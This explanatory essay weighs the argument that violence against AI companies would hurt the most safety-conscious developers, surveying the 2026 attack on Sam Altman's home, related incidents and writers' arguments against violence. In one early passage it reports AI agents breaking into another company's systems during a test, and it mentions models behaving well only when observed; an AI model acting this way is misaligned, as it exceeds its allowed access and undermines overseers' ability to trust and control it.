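# Would attacks on AI developers fall hardest on the most safety-conscious ones?

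## The argument and the events behind it

One argument against violence toward artificial intelligence (AI) companies is that it could benefit less careful developers. The AI developers that an outsider can most easily find are well-known Western firms with ordinary offices, famous executives and staff whose job is to make the technology safer. If an attack held back one of those firms, a less careful company, government programme or country might take its place. An attacker who feared an AI disaster would then have made that disaster more likely.

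The argument concerns only the consequences of violence, and the moral case against violence does not depend on it. Setting fire to somebody's home would still be a crime and a wrong even if every premise were false. The argument is meant to give a reason against violence to someone who already believes that AI may kill everyone and wonders whether stakes that high could justify it.

### Developers, safety work and the fear of extinction

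A *frontier developer* is a company or public body that trains AI models (the programs behind products such as ChatGPT) at or near the highest current level of capability. As of October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google clearly belong to the group, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI are close enough to count. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI train models somewhat behind the best American ones. Any developer close behind a rival can benefit from that rival's setback, even if it isn't in second place, so the exact boundary of the group is not very important. The *lead* is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next in capability. Outsiders can only estimate it, because developers keep some of their strongest models private.

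Most of these companies employ a safety team that tests models before public release for dangerous abilities and habits, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into computers, or behaving well only when observed. The team then tries to remove or contain what it finds. A *safety framework* is a policy that a developer writes, publishes and can revise, stating which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Typically, the developer sets a threshold for some ability and promises stricter security, narrower access or a delay for any model that crosses it.

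A *safety-conscious developer* here means one that does more than its rivals to find and limit the dangers of its models, judged by its actions rather than its statements. This can be hard to judge, as OpenAI's record shows. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, OpenAI held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra over security concerns, as a careful developer would. But the safety group's lawsuit concerns an incident in July 2026, when some 700 of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state's attorney general has also sued over the incident and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, while OpenAI says he has singled it out for a problem every major lab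 has identified.

People who fear extinction worry that an AI system better than humans at planning, research and persuasion might pursue something its developers never intended, and that by then nobody could correct it or switch it off. Developers train a model on large amounts of data and reward it for good results, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, so they cannot fully tell what aims or dispositions it ends up with. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, calls the creation of minds more powerful than humans an existential threat to humanity, and thinks this is obvious. Plenty of researchers disagree, and to many people the idea sounds like science fiction.

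Industry leaders, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have voiced a version of the same fear, saying that AI could bring mass unemployment or mass destruction, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. The public is also pessimistic about AI, but mostly because of more immediate concerns such as jobs and human relationships, according to polls. So a person can dislike AI companies without fearing extinction, and the argument about who gains would have to be different for someone whose grievance is a lost job.

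### The four premises

In full, the argument runs:

1. Attackers strike the developers they can reach.
2. The developers they can reach are the more careful ones.
3. A setback to one developer passes the lead to others.
4. Those others are more dangerous.

Therefore attacks on AI developers raise the very risk that the attacker fears.

Premise 1 is a claim about how attackers choose targets. *Reachability* is how exposed a developer's people and premises are to outsiders through publicity, location and openness. A company can be reachable in one of these ways but not another. The evidence on Premise 1 is in the section "Which targets attackers have chosen".

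Premise 2 links how reachable a developer is to how careful it is. This link is at most a fact about the present industry, in which the firms with public faces and the firms with published safety frameworks happen to be largely the same. "Whether the reachable developers are the careful ones" compares the developers' safety practices.

Premise 3 depends on *displacement*, which happens when a developer suffers a setback and its staff, money, customers or technical lead pass to others. Displacement to other companies and displacement to states need separate evidence, which is covered in "Whether a setback for one company passes the lead to another" and "Whether the lead would pass to governments or other countries".

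Premise 2 compares the reachable developers with their rivals in general, whereas premise 4 is about the particular rivals that would gain. Suppose ten developers compete, an attacker harms the third most careful, and its engineers and customers all move to the most careful. Premise 2 would be true in that case, but the conclusion would still be false. For rival companies, most of the evidence on premise 4 comes from the safety comparison made for premise 2. For governments and other countries, the evidence is in the discussion of whether the lead would pass to them.

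The conclusion is about *differential harm*, which weakens careful developers more than careless ones and so changes who leads. For example, suppose developer A is careful and is nine months ahead of developer B, which is careless. If an attack delays A by three months, A still leads by six months, but it has lost time it could have spent on testing without B overtaking it. If the attack delays A by a full year, B leads by three months.

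The argument also relies on an assumption missing from the four premises, that the damage from a worse leader would outweigh the value of any delay. In the example, if B has been copying A's methods, B loses time as well, and the whole field reaches dangerous capabilities somewhat later. Somebody who fears those capabilities would count the delay as a gain. Whether the conclusion follows therefore depends on the relative size of the damage and the gain, which refining the premises cannot settle. "How large the differential harm could be" attempts an estimate.

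### Sam Kirchner's disappearance

Two events made this academic question a practical one. The first involved Stop AI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI. The group had an explicit policy of nonviolence from the start and counts property damage as violence. Its members liked to cite *Why Civil Resistance Works*, a study by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan of why nonviolent movements succeed more often than violent ones.

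In 2025 Sam Kirchner, a former leader of the group, disappeared after indicating that he might use violence against OpenAI. At least one campaigner against AI risk was worried enough to call AI companies and warn their security staff. No attack by Kirchner had come to light by the following April, so his case is evidence of a possible threat to OpenAI, not of an attack. It also showed that a group's stated commitment to nonviolence could not guarantee the conduct of everyone who had belonged to it, even when the group took the research on the subject seriously.

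### The attack of 10 April 2026

The second event was an actual attack. FBI special agent Villalobos (2026) gave the government's account in a sworn affidavit, *Criminal Complaint*. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters and hit the glass doors with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, and by early May officials had not said whether Altman was at home.

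The police found a three-part document on him. In the first part, he wrote, according to Villalobos, that he had killed or attempted to kill Altman, and that anyone who urged others to commit crimes must lead by example. He also listed apparent chief executives and board members of AI companies, along with investors. The second part, titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", was about the danger of AI to humanity. The third part was a letter to Altman in case he lived.

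The stated motive is therefore the fear that the argument about differential harm addresses. But Villalobos wrote the affidavit to justify an arrest and left out facts that she did not need for that purpose, and no court has yet tested it. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama's public defender, Diamond Ward, attributed his actions to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and described him as a public advocate of peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. The two accounts can both be true, because a person in a psychotic state can hold a belief that many sane people also hold. But if Ward is right about his condition, it is doubtful that any argument about who would gain could have dissuaded him.

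Moreno-Gama had a list of people at several companies and went to the home of the most famous, Altman. He travelled from Texas to do it, so he didn't choose Altman for living nearby. Publicity seems a better explanation, which would fit premise 1, but he may equally well have picked the man he blamed most. thezvi guesses that anxiety about Mythos, a model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic, triggered the attack. If that guess is right, alarm about one developer's work led to an attack on another, which would be striking support for the premise.

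PauseAI, a group that campaigns against AI risk and wants a halt to the training of more powerful models, had to explain its connection to the accused man. It said he had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* that he had posted about 34 messages there. None explicitly called for violence, but one was flagged as "ambiguous".

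### The prosecution

Moreno-Gama faces two sets of charges. On 13 April, federal prosecutors charged him with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The relevant statute counts incendiary devices as firearms. The U.S. Attorney's Office, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), quoted U.S. Attorney Craig Missakian as saying that prosecutors would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Some press accounts omitted that condition.

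California's charges are heavier. They include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home, with penalties ranging from 19 years to life. Ward called the case a "property crime, at best" and accused prosecutors of seeking favour with a billionaire, according to WTOP News' *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home* (2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins replied that the attack was targeted and that she would have brought the same case for any San Franciscan. The judge refused bail. He also barred Moreno-Gama from approaching or contacting Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he ever leaves jail, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*.

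Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court on 1 May and pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. The most recent report on the case, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), covers a hearing on 8 July. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant gets treatment instead of an ordinary prosecution. Ward told reporters that the defence was not pursuing diversion for the time being, and that her client had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial.

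### The incident two days later

Early on Sunday 12 April somebody fired a shot from a moving vehicle outside Altman's home. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* and other outlets described this as a second attack. Police arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge of a firearm, according to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing*, an offence that does not involve aiming at anyone. OpenAI then told Fox News, in a statement that thezvi reproduced, that the incident was unrelated and that there was no indication that anybody had targeted the house. The shooting therefore probably does not belong on lists of attacks on AI executives. Even Axios, which had counted it and also mentioned gunfire at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who backed a data centre, saw no clear trend of AI-related violence.

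### Other arguments from consequences

Groups that warn about AI condemned the firebombing at once. thezvi called such violence immoral and ineffective, and explained that people in his position write so much about its ineffectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that it is immoral. He also collected posts taunting people who worry about AI by claiming that anyone who truly expected extinction would be attacking the companies. Anyone answering them has to explain why violence would not help, and the argument that attacks would fall hardest on the most safety-conscious developers is only one possible explanation.

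The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has made the redundancy argument, which is that harming one developer would not stop AI because others would carry on the work, whether or not they are any worse. Another argument is that violence in a movement's name discredits that movement, and two days after the firebombing the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan told "doomers" to look at what they had helped incite. Others warn that violence brings in the security services and leads governments to treat AI as a security matter, with less public oversight and less room for international cooperation. Unlike the argument from differential harm, all three could hold even if every developer were equally careful.

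## Who has made the argument, and who has made a different one

Nobody seems to have published the full argument that violence would fall mainly on careful AI developers and benefit careless ones. Several writers have made parts of it, most of them while arguing for something else. The most complete early version, from 2022, is about shaming AI companies. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the redundancy argument instead in his long essay against attacking AI companies.

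### Scott Alexander on shame

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote "Why Not Slow AI Progress?" in 2022 to answer readers who often asked him why people who fear AI don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He began by ruling out anything violent or illegal, because it would make the movement lose all its support at once. He considered milder hostility, such as coldness towards friends who take jobs advancing AI, public shaming, and lobbying for burdensome regulation.

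Alexander's case against shaming began with his fear of a race between AI companies. If many compete to be first to human-level AI, they have little time for safety problems that don't stop their products from working. A team with a clear lead could study those problems at its own pace and release nothing until it was confident. Alexander therefore wanted the leading teams to stay ahead, because he thought they were the ones that cared about safety. He named DeepMind (Google's AI company), OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued that people worried about AI had helped start all three. DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to set up a company they described as more careful.

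Alexander argued that a shaming campaign would do the most harm to the companies most capable of feeling shame. Their leaders might reconsider and slow down, or their employees might grumble and quit. Firms just behind them, such as Facebook and Salesforce, would then take the lead. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called warnings about extinction irresponsible. Alexander thought OpenAI, by contrast, would probably try whatever half-finished safety methods researchers had come up with, even if they took time and money. He asked whether his readers would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He later added China in 2048 as a third possibility, because American regulation would not slow China down.

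Alexander admitted that he had made up the dates. He said that if the real choice was between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might transform safety research so much that even sceptical companies would pay attention. His conclusion therefore depends on the delay being short compared with the difference in how careful the developers are, and he had no evidence about the size of either.

He also gave reasons that don't depend on who leads. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models, and open hostility might end that. It might also lead AI researchers elsewhere, most of whom were neutral or friendly towards safety work, to see its supporters the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

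Alexander's piece makes a different argument, about shame rather than violence. Shame works through conscience, so almost by definition it affects a company that worries about danger more than one that doesn't. A fire damages a careless company just as badly as a careful one, so violence would fall hardest on careful companies only if they were also easier to reach. Alexander came closest to saying this when he remarked that hostility would damage the companies closest to the safety movement and have a harder time damaging those further away. However, he meant closeness of outlook and acquaintance, neither of which an attacker needs.

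### How Alexander's ranking has aged

Alexander's list of firms just behind the leaders needs the most correction. Meta (formerly Facebook) still belongs on it, but xAI, which didn't exist when he wrote, has replaced Salesforce. China also looks less far behind than it did in his example.

The three companies Alexander considered careful are harder to judge, given OpenAI's mixed record since 2022, and he had doubts himself at the time. He noted that Google had been stripping DeepMind of its autonomy, and he joked that Anthropic would probably end up building the thing it warned about. He also conceded that the founding of OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, even though he wanted to keep OpenAI in front to avoid races.

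*What just happened?* takes a harsher view of the same history. According to this essay, the three leading companies pushed hard towards human-level AI "under the banner of safety", and researchers who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend) played a major part in making AI more capable. If that is right, Alexander's evidence shows what the founders worried about, but little about how their companies would behave. His ranking might still hold, because a company can be dangerous and still be more careful than its rivals.

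### Cautious and reckless companies in other debates

Other writers have applied the same reasoning to subjects unrelated to violence. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* applies it to safety research ("p(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). According to the essay, without regulation, companies can choose whether to use the safety methods that researchers invent. Cautious companies adopt them and slow down, which lets reckless companies that ignore them pull ahead. The leading company therefore tends to be more reckless than it would otherwise have been.

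As with shame, a careful company suffers here because it takes on a burden that its rivals refuse. The essay's remedy is more advocacy and policy work, so that the safety standards bind everyone. Alexander was open to something similar. He said he would set aside his libertarian objections to rules that let only a few big companies work on human-level AI, and made them do it slowly. Both writers treat harm to the careful as a reason to apply pressure evenly rather than to leave the industry alone.

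In *Anthropic delenda est*, the campaigner Elmore argues against sparing careful developers. Her title is Latin for "Anthropic must be destroyed", but she is writing about advocacy, and she thinks only a pause in AI development can bring the company down. To people who urged her to criticise only xAI, OpenAI and DeepMind, she replies that if those companies fell, Anthropic would be "the last one standing" and campaigners would have won the race for it. Elmore accepts that one company's setback is another's gain, but denies that a reputation for care makes Anthropic an acceptable winner. Someone who agrees with her would need a reason to oppose violence other than the harm it would do to safety-conscious developers.

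### Yudkowsky's redundancy argument

Soon after the firebombing of Sam Altman's home, Yudkowsky (2026) argued in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that such attacks are useless as well as wrong. He expects a superintelligence to kill everyone on Earth, whichever country it comes from, so he thinks a ban on building one achieves nothing unless it works everywhere. Impeding one executive, one researcher or one company, he writes, "does not change where AI is heading".

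Most of Yudkowsky's examples are about replacement. If Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would fire him and appoint somebody else. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would move to other companies. Nvidia cannot meet the demand for its AI training chips, so if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips it no longer needed. No single researcher holds an essential secret. If one of them died, he writes, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later.

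Yudkowsky argues that closing down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, slightly later. He expects the delay to be less than 5%, since the pace of research is not proportional to the number of people doing it. In many other causes, partial success is worth something. Stopping one coal-fired power station, for example, leaves the world a little cooler. For AI, Yudkowsky wants a treaty that gathers the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, with governments prepared to enforce it.

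Yudkowsky's argument shares only one assumption with the argument from differential harm, which is that when a company suffers a setback, its staff and resources go to its rivals. He does not say that attackers reach careful companies first, or that the rivals who gain are worse. In his view, founders and investors in this industry "have been selected to be blind to difficulties", and he names the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic in the same sentence as Musk, whose plan is to build a superintelligence that values truth and keeps humans around as a source of truth. He grants that Anthropic seems to be trying to behave well. He also says its model Mythos could in theory have done as much damage as a hostile state.

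So Yudkowsky's case neither needs the argument from differential harm nor supports it. At full strength, the two arguments conflict. If a superintelligence from any developer would kill everyone, it makes no difference who builds it, and an attack that hands the lead to a careless company doesn't make the outcome worse. Differential harm only matters if careful developers have a better chance of avoiding disaster. Someone who is unsure whether Yudkowsky is right can give some weight to both arguments, but nobody can fully accept his view and also object that an attack helps a less careful company.

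Redundancy implies that an attack would not help, but not that it would make things worse, as people sometimes conclude. Yudkowsky's argument that it would make things worse is about the movement's reputation. He says that movements with nonviolent doctrines achieve their goals more often, especially in countries with working police forces, and that outbursts of violence have already harmed his own cause. One commenter on the essay, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 80% confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40% confident that it backfires, and knew of no decent direct evidence on movements that mix violent and peaceful protest. If this reading of the research is right, the case that violence fails is stronger than the case that it does damage. If attacks fell hardest on the most safety-conscious developers, that would be a separate source of damage, whatever the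 public thought of the movement.

Other commenters questioned whether local setbacks are pointless. One suggested that if Google's lab closed while Google was ahead, the world might gain months in which to pass laws or make progress on safety. This commenter was defending local efforts in general, and another replied that political violence makes it harder to build the coalitions that a global agreement depends on. The point about time is still fair, because Yudkowsky wants a treaty, which takes time to negotiate, so he can't consistently treat a few months as worthless. A better answer is that violence would delay the treaty more than it delayed the companies. Somebody in a separate online discussion made a similar comparison, guessing that even a very successful cyberattack would gain about a week and delay diplomacy by years.

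### Writings that do not ask who would gain

Several other well-argued pieces against violence don't address which developers would benefit. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks nothing hurts the cause more than violence. He makes this case without ranking the companies, and elsewhere in the piece he places them rather close together. He writes that OpenAI's mission was to make sure that human-level AI goes safely, and that OpenAI is not doing that, but neither, for the most part, is Anthropic or anyone else.

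The AI researcher David Krueger also wrote in response to the firebombing. He warns that violence could discredit the movement and bring a government crackdown. As an example of a discredited movement he gives environmentalism, where a few activists committed arson and sabotage, nearly always against property. Their actions put the word "ecoterrorist" into the language and made the whole movement look more extreme than it was. Krueger is more cautious than some about the research on nonviolence, because it mostly covers campaigns for independence or a change of regime rather than for a particular policy. He accuses AI companies in general of recklessly endangering everyone, and makes no exception for the careful ones.

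nablatheta, in *Terrorism is bad actually*, gives two reasons beyond the plain moral one. Modern societies let people settle disputes with arguments instead of force, so that even a weak individual can sue a large corporation and win. Terrorism breaks that arrangement, and it fails in practice largely because people want to protect the arrangement and therefore punish it. The courts jail the attacker, sympathisers turn away, and the dead become martyrs. This explains more than a bare claim that violence doesn't work, although one reader objected that when terrorists succeed, people later call them liberators and forget to count them. The explanation also has no connection with safety practice. The public would presumably be just as outraged by an attack on the most careless company in the industry.

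A post on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk at length, criticizes most of these writers for addressing only the case of a lone attacker. Its author had talked to a friend who felt that anyone who truly expected superintelligence would want to stop its builders by force. The friend might reply to Yudkowsky by imagining an attack on the whole industry at once. The author answers that such an attack could not happen in practice because it would take thousands of people working together in secret. To the author, a global ban looks easy by comparison, since governments can negotiate it in the open and approach it through smaller laws.

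The argument about differential harm would not help answer the friend. It applies only when an attack harms some companies and misses others, because damage spread evenly over every developer would leave their relative positions unchanged. But it does apply to any attack that one person or a small group could manage, and one man carried out the attack on Altman's home.

### The nearest statements about violence

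Another LessWrong post, *Rejecting violence as an AI safety strategy*, comes closer. It lists 18 ways violence against AI developers would increase the risk of extinction, three of which resemble parts of the argument from differential harm.

One argument is that AI development spans several continents and involves thousands of researchers, so attacks on individuals would probably move talent and money to more secure places "without altering the fundamental trajectory". The post doesn't claim that people in those places would take less care, and a company could move its staff to a guarded site and keep the same safety policies. The argument therefore belongs with Yudkowsky's point that the work would go on.

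According to the post, conflict also favors leaders who are comfortable with secrecy, confrontation and quick decisions over those inclined to caution and openness. Its third point is that if the public came to associate concern about AI with violence, the most careful researchers would avoid the field, and those who remained would be more tolerant of risk. Both effects would make AI development more dangerous, but by making the same companies or the whole profession worse, without changing which companies lead. An attack on a careless company could cause them just as easily. If an attack on one company also frightened its rivals into changing their leaders, the order of the companies might stay the same while all of them became less careful.

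The post also predicts that companies would respond to violence by classifying their research, cancelling external audits and removing protections for whistleblowers. The more open and careful companies would have the most to lose, since a company that never allowed audits has none to cancel, but the post doesn't draw this conclusion.

Nearly all of the 18 points are predictions qualified with "likely" or "could", and the post cites no cases to support them. One commenter drew the opposite lesson from environmentalism to the one Krueger drew, saying that the public can tell a militant fringe from mainstream climate campaigners and that the fringe has done the mainstream little harm. Neither Krueger nor the commenter gave figures. Another commenter objected that supporters of terrorism are unlikely to correct a post like this, so its mistakes can spread unchallenged. The author accepted the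 point and reported having asked two AI systems to look for errors. One suggested adding the best case for violence, but the author declined, fearing that people would quote it out of context. The decision is understandable, but it means that arguments of this kind get less testing than most.

The nearest thing to the full argument is in a LessWrong discussion of why violence against AI labs is taboo. Most of the answers are about morality, law or reputation. One is that people who think their own case is an exception to the rule against violence are nearly always wrong, and another is that planning violence is itself a crime. But one participant writes that violence helps unaligned AI, meaning AI with aims that nobody intended, more than it helps aligned AI. The participant argues that attacks might drive research underground, which would slow it down but also make it almost certain that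 superintelligence arrived through uncoordinated competition. The discussion also includes a scenario, compared to the Troubles in Northern Ireland, in which the two sides in a violent conflict build AI weapons as fast as they can and neither bothers to make them safe.

The claim that violence favours unaligned AI has nearly the same conclusion as the argument from differential harm, though it includes a concession that an attack might gain some time. It differs in attributing the damage to secrecy and hostility, which would affect careful and careless developers alike. The premise that the careful companies are the easiest to attack appears neither in this discussion nor in any of the other writings against violence. It has no published defence, so the evidence for it has to come from the attacks themselves and from the companies' safety records.

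## Which targets attackers have chosen

The argument needs the claim that an attacker who could blame any of several developers will pick the one that is easiest to find and approach. This is stronger than the premise that attackers strike the developers they can reach, which sounds almost like a truism. Only one known attack has hit a frontier developer, so much of the evidence has to come from attacks on other people connected with AI and from older campaigns against other technologies.

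### Exposure, symbolism and blame

Research on terrorism explains attackers' choice of target mainly by exposure, symbolic value and perceived blame. Attackers tend to choose people and places they can find and approach, and if one target becomes better protected, they may turn to another that stands for the same thing. They also want an audience, and famous victims get more attention. Blame matters because anger is more likely to turn violent when people can direct it at a named person or organisation. Such a target is *attributable*, meaning its visible role in the technology makes it look responsible, whether or not it did much to cause the harm.

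Blame is often hard to place with AI. If an algorithm rejects someone's benefits claim, its designers may have finished their work months earlier without ever hearing of the claimant, and perhaps no official made the decision. The claimant may then direct their anger at whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local politician who approved a data centre.

The person who is easiest to attack may not be the best symbol or the person most to blame. The engineers behind an important advance may bear more responsibility for it than their chief executive, but most strangers couldn't name them. The chief executive is famous and widely blamed, but can afford protection. A councillor who voted for a data centre is easy to find, but has had almost no part in developing AI. Publicity makes a person both easier to find and more valuable as a symbol, so an attack on somebody famous isn't enough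 alone to establish which of the two mattered.

AI executives have also helped the public to blame them, by giving warnings that anyone who fears extinction can quote against them. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, a column written just after the attack on Altman's home, recalls that Elon Musk spoke in 2014 of "summoning the demon". In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In 2023 he, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But these executives' companies have very different reputations for safety, so such warnings probably don't steer attackers towards the careful ones in particular.

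The only clear case so far doesn't fit well with the theory that attackers who fear extinction would choose targets according to what might delay the technology, and care less about symbols, because they want to prevent a future harm. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, writes that Daniel Moreno-Gama, the man accused of the attack on Altman's home, had reportedly suggested "Luigi'ing" chief executives in a podcast interview months earlier. The word refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. If the report is right, Moreno-Gama was thinking of chief executives as a type of target months before the attack. Together with his written wish to set an example, that suggests he was choosing a symbol.

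### The record for 2025 and 2026

Nobody knows how many anti-technology attacks there have been. Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, says that no comprehensive global database exists and that such attacks are often misclassified. The literature often describes even Kaczynski, the most famous anti-technology terrorist, as an environmentalist. Lubrano adds that attacks on less prominent people have received less attention. The known cases therefore probably overstate attackers' interest in famous people.

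McCabe (2026) reviewed the record of anti-AI violence in *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The Brazilian magazine Exame summarises the findings in *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026). Two American attacks, both in April 2026, met McCabe's definition of terrorism, which requires an intention to kill and a political aim pursued by intimidating a wider public. One was the attack on Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody died in either attack, and McCabe found no link between the attackers and no organisation behind them.

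The other attack was in Indianapolis, where somebody fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, shortly before 1 a.m. on 6 April. Gibson and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a zoning change for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly supported the project, but residents worried about pollution and the centre's use of water and electricity. Police called the shooting a targeted attack. According to Exame, there was no known arrest by late October, so the note is the main evidence of motive.

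The attacker chose a local man with a visible connection to the project over the commission that had approved it, the company behind it, or any company that might later use it. This suggests that exposure affects whom attackers target, but it only weakly supports the argument that attacks would fall hardest on careful developers. If exposure were all that mattered, they would mostly attack local officials rather than frontier developers.

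A looser count includes attacks in Europe, possible threats, and attacks whose motive is unclear.

| Date | Target | Reported motive | Frontier developer involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Tesla showroom in Salem, Oregon | None reported | No, though Tesla's chief executive also runs xAI |
| 2025 | OpenAI (possible threat from Sam Kirchner) | Opposition to advanced AI | Yes |
| Early 2026 | Electricity supply in Berlin | Opposition to technology | No |
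| Around the start of April 2026 | Unknown (police in Rome detained a suspect) | Kaczynski's ideas | None known |
| 6 April 2026 | Councillor's home in Indianapolis | Opposition to data centres | No |
| 6 April 2026 | Electricity supply near Bourges, France | Anarchism | No |
| 10 April 2026 | Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of extinction | Yes |
| June 2026 | Substation serving data centres in Mesa, Arizona | None reported | No |

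Several of these cases barely belong in a record of AI-related violence. Adam Lansky, who attacked the Tesla showroom, damaged seven vehicles and caused at least $500,000 in losses. Townhall's *Oregon Man Pleads Guilty to Firebombing Tesla Dealership* (2026) gives no motive, and many attacks on Tesla that year were protests against Musk's politics. His case does bear on exposure, because Lansky lived less than a mile from the showroom, while Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco from Texas.

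The Arizona case is just as unclear. According to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026), a grand jury has indicted a man over an explosion and fire that caused $150,000 in damage at the substation, and his trial should begin in March. The substation served data centres, but it belonged to an electricity company, and KJZZ reports no motive. In Europe, the alleged sabotage near Bourges cut power to arms factories. Vulkangruppe, the group behind the Berlin blackout, had sabotaged Tesla in 2024. Lubrano treats the European cases as anti-technology extremism, but none of them hit an AI developer.

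Threats are far more common than attacks, and most of the recorded ones concern data centres. *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*, an article on the Israeli news site Ynet, summarises a CNN investigation that found police in dozens of American communities had received more than 100 calls about such threats in a year. About 70 cases involved alleged threats, intimidation or planned attacks, but hardly any of the threats led to violence. In Troy, Illinois, police arrested a man who had written on Facebook that people should start shooting those involved in a proposed data centre. He called himself a moderate Republican, said others had taken his words out of context, and complained that the mayor and council weren't listening.

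The same investigation counted more than ten bomb threats against data centre building sites. The sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, known as the world's data centre capital, received reports of at least nine in a year. The threats seem to occur where the data centres are, as we would expect if attackers choose targets by how exposed they are. But people who live beside a data centre also have the most reason to resent it, so we would see the same pattern if attackers choose targets they blame.

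Local officials attract anger partly because they have power over data centre projects. Over 500 towns limit the building of data centres, according to *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* (Tom's Hardware). Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*, report arrests of residents at public meetings as well as threats to officials. An arrest at a council meeting may involve no violence, so counts that combine arrests with threats would exaggerate the danger.

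### What one attack on a developer can show

The record contains one attack and one possible threat against frontier developers, both directed at OpenAI. Someone choosing at random among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would pick OpenAI one time in five, so a single attack is very weak evidence of any pattern. The absence of reported attacks on Chinese developers is also weak evidence, because almost all the reports come from America and Europe.

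More cases like these would make chance a less likely explanation, but they wouldn't settle why attackers chose OpenAI. It makes the best-known AI product and has the best-known chief executive, and many people who fear AI blame it for starting the AI race. Attackers guided by exposure, symbolism or blame would all tend to pick it. Separating these explanations would require a case in which they pointed to different developers, and none has occurred.

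The distinction matters because blame can shift between developers. If attackers choose targets by exposure, they threaten developers with public faces and ordinary offices, as the argument claims. If they choose by blame, they threaten whichever developer frightened people consider most dangerous at the time. That could be a company with a large safety team, but if a careless company had just caused a disaster, it would probably be that company. An attack might then help a more careful rival, and the argument would fail in that case even though its premises about the industry had once been true.

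### Data centres and chip plants

Another objection is that somebody serious about slowing AI would attack data centres or chip plants instead of researchers and executives. Lubrano's account of earlier violence gives this some support. He describes two long-standing patterns, attacks on people who represent technology and attacks on infrastructure and companies. Attacks on well-known people spread the attackers' message and appeal to others with a grievance. Attacks on infrastructure are more strategic, because the attackers believe the whole technological system depends on it. Lubrano expects both patterns to continue.

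However, people sometimes attack infrastructure without a strategy. In 2020, attackers destroyed about 90 mobile phone masts in Britain during a wave of false claims linking 5G networks to COVID-19. The masts were nearby, and the attackers blamed them directly for the supposed harm.

States at war have also struck data centres. Mint's *Decoded* reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes those strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centres. The targets these governments chose in wartime are a poor guide to what a private person who fears AI would attack.

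The objection is plausible, but the recent record neither confirms nor refutes it. None of the incidents in the table involved a chip plant. The attacks on infrastructure hit electricity supplies, and the attackers' motives were either unreported or much broader than AI.

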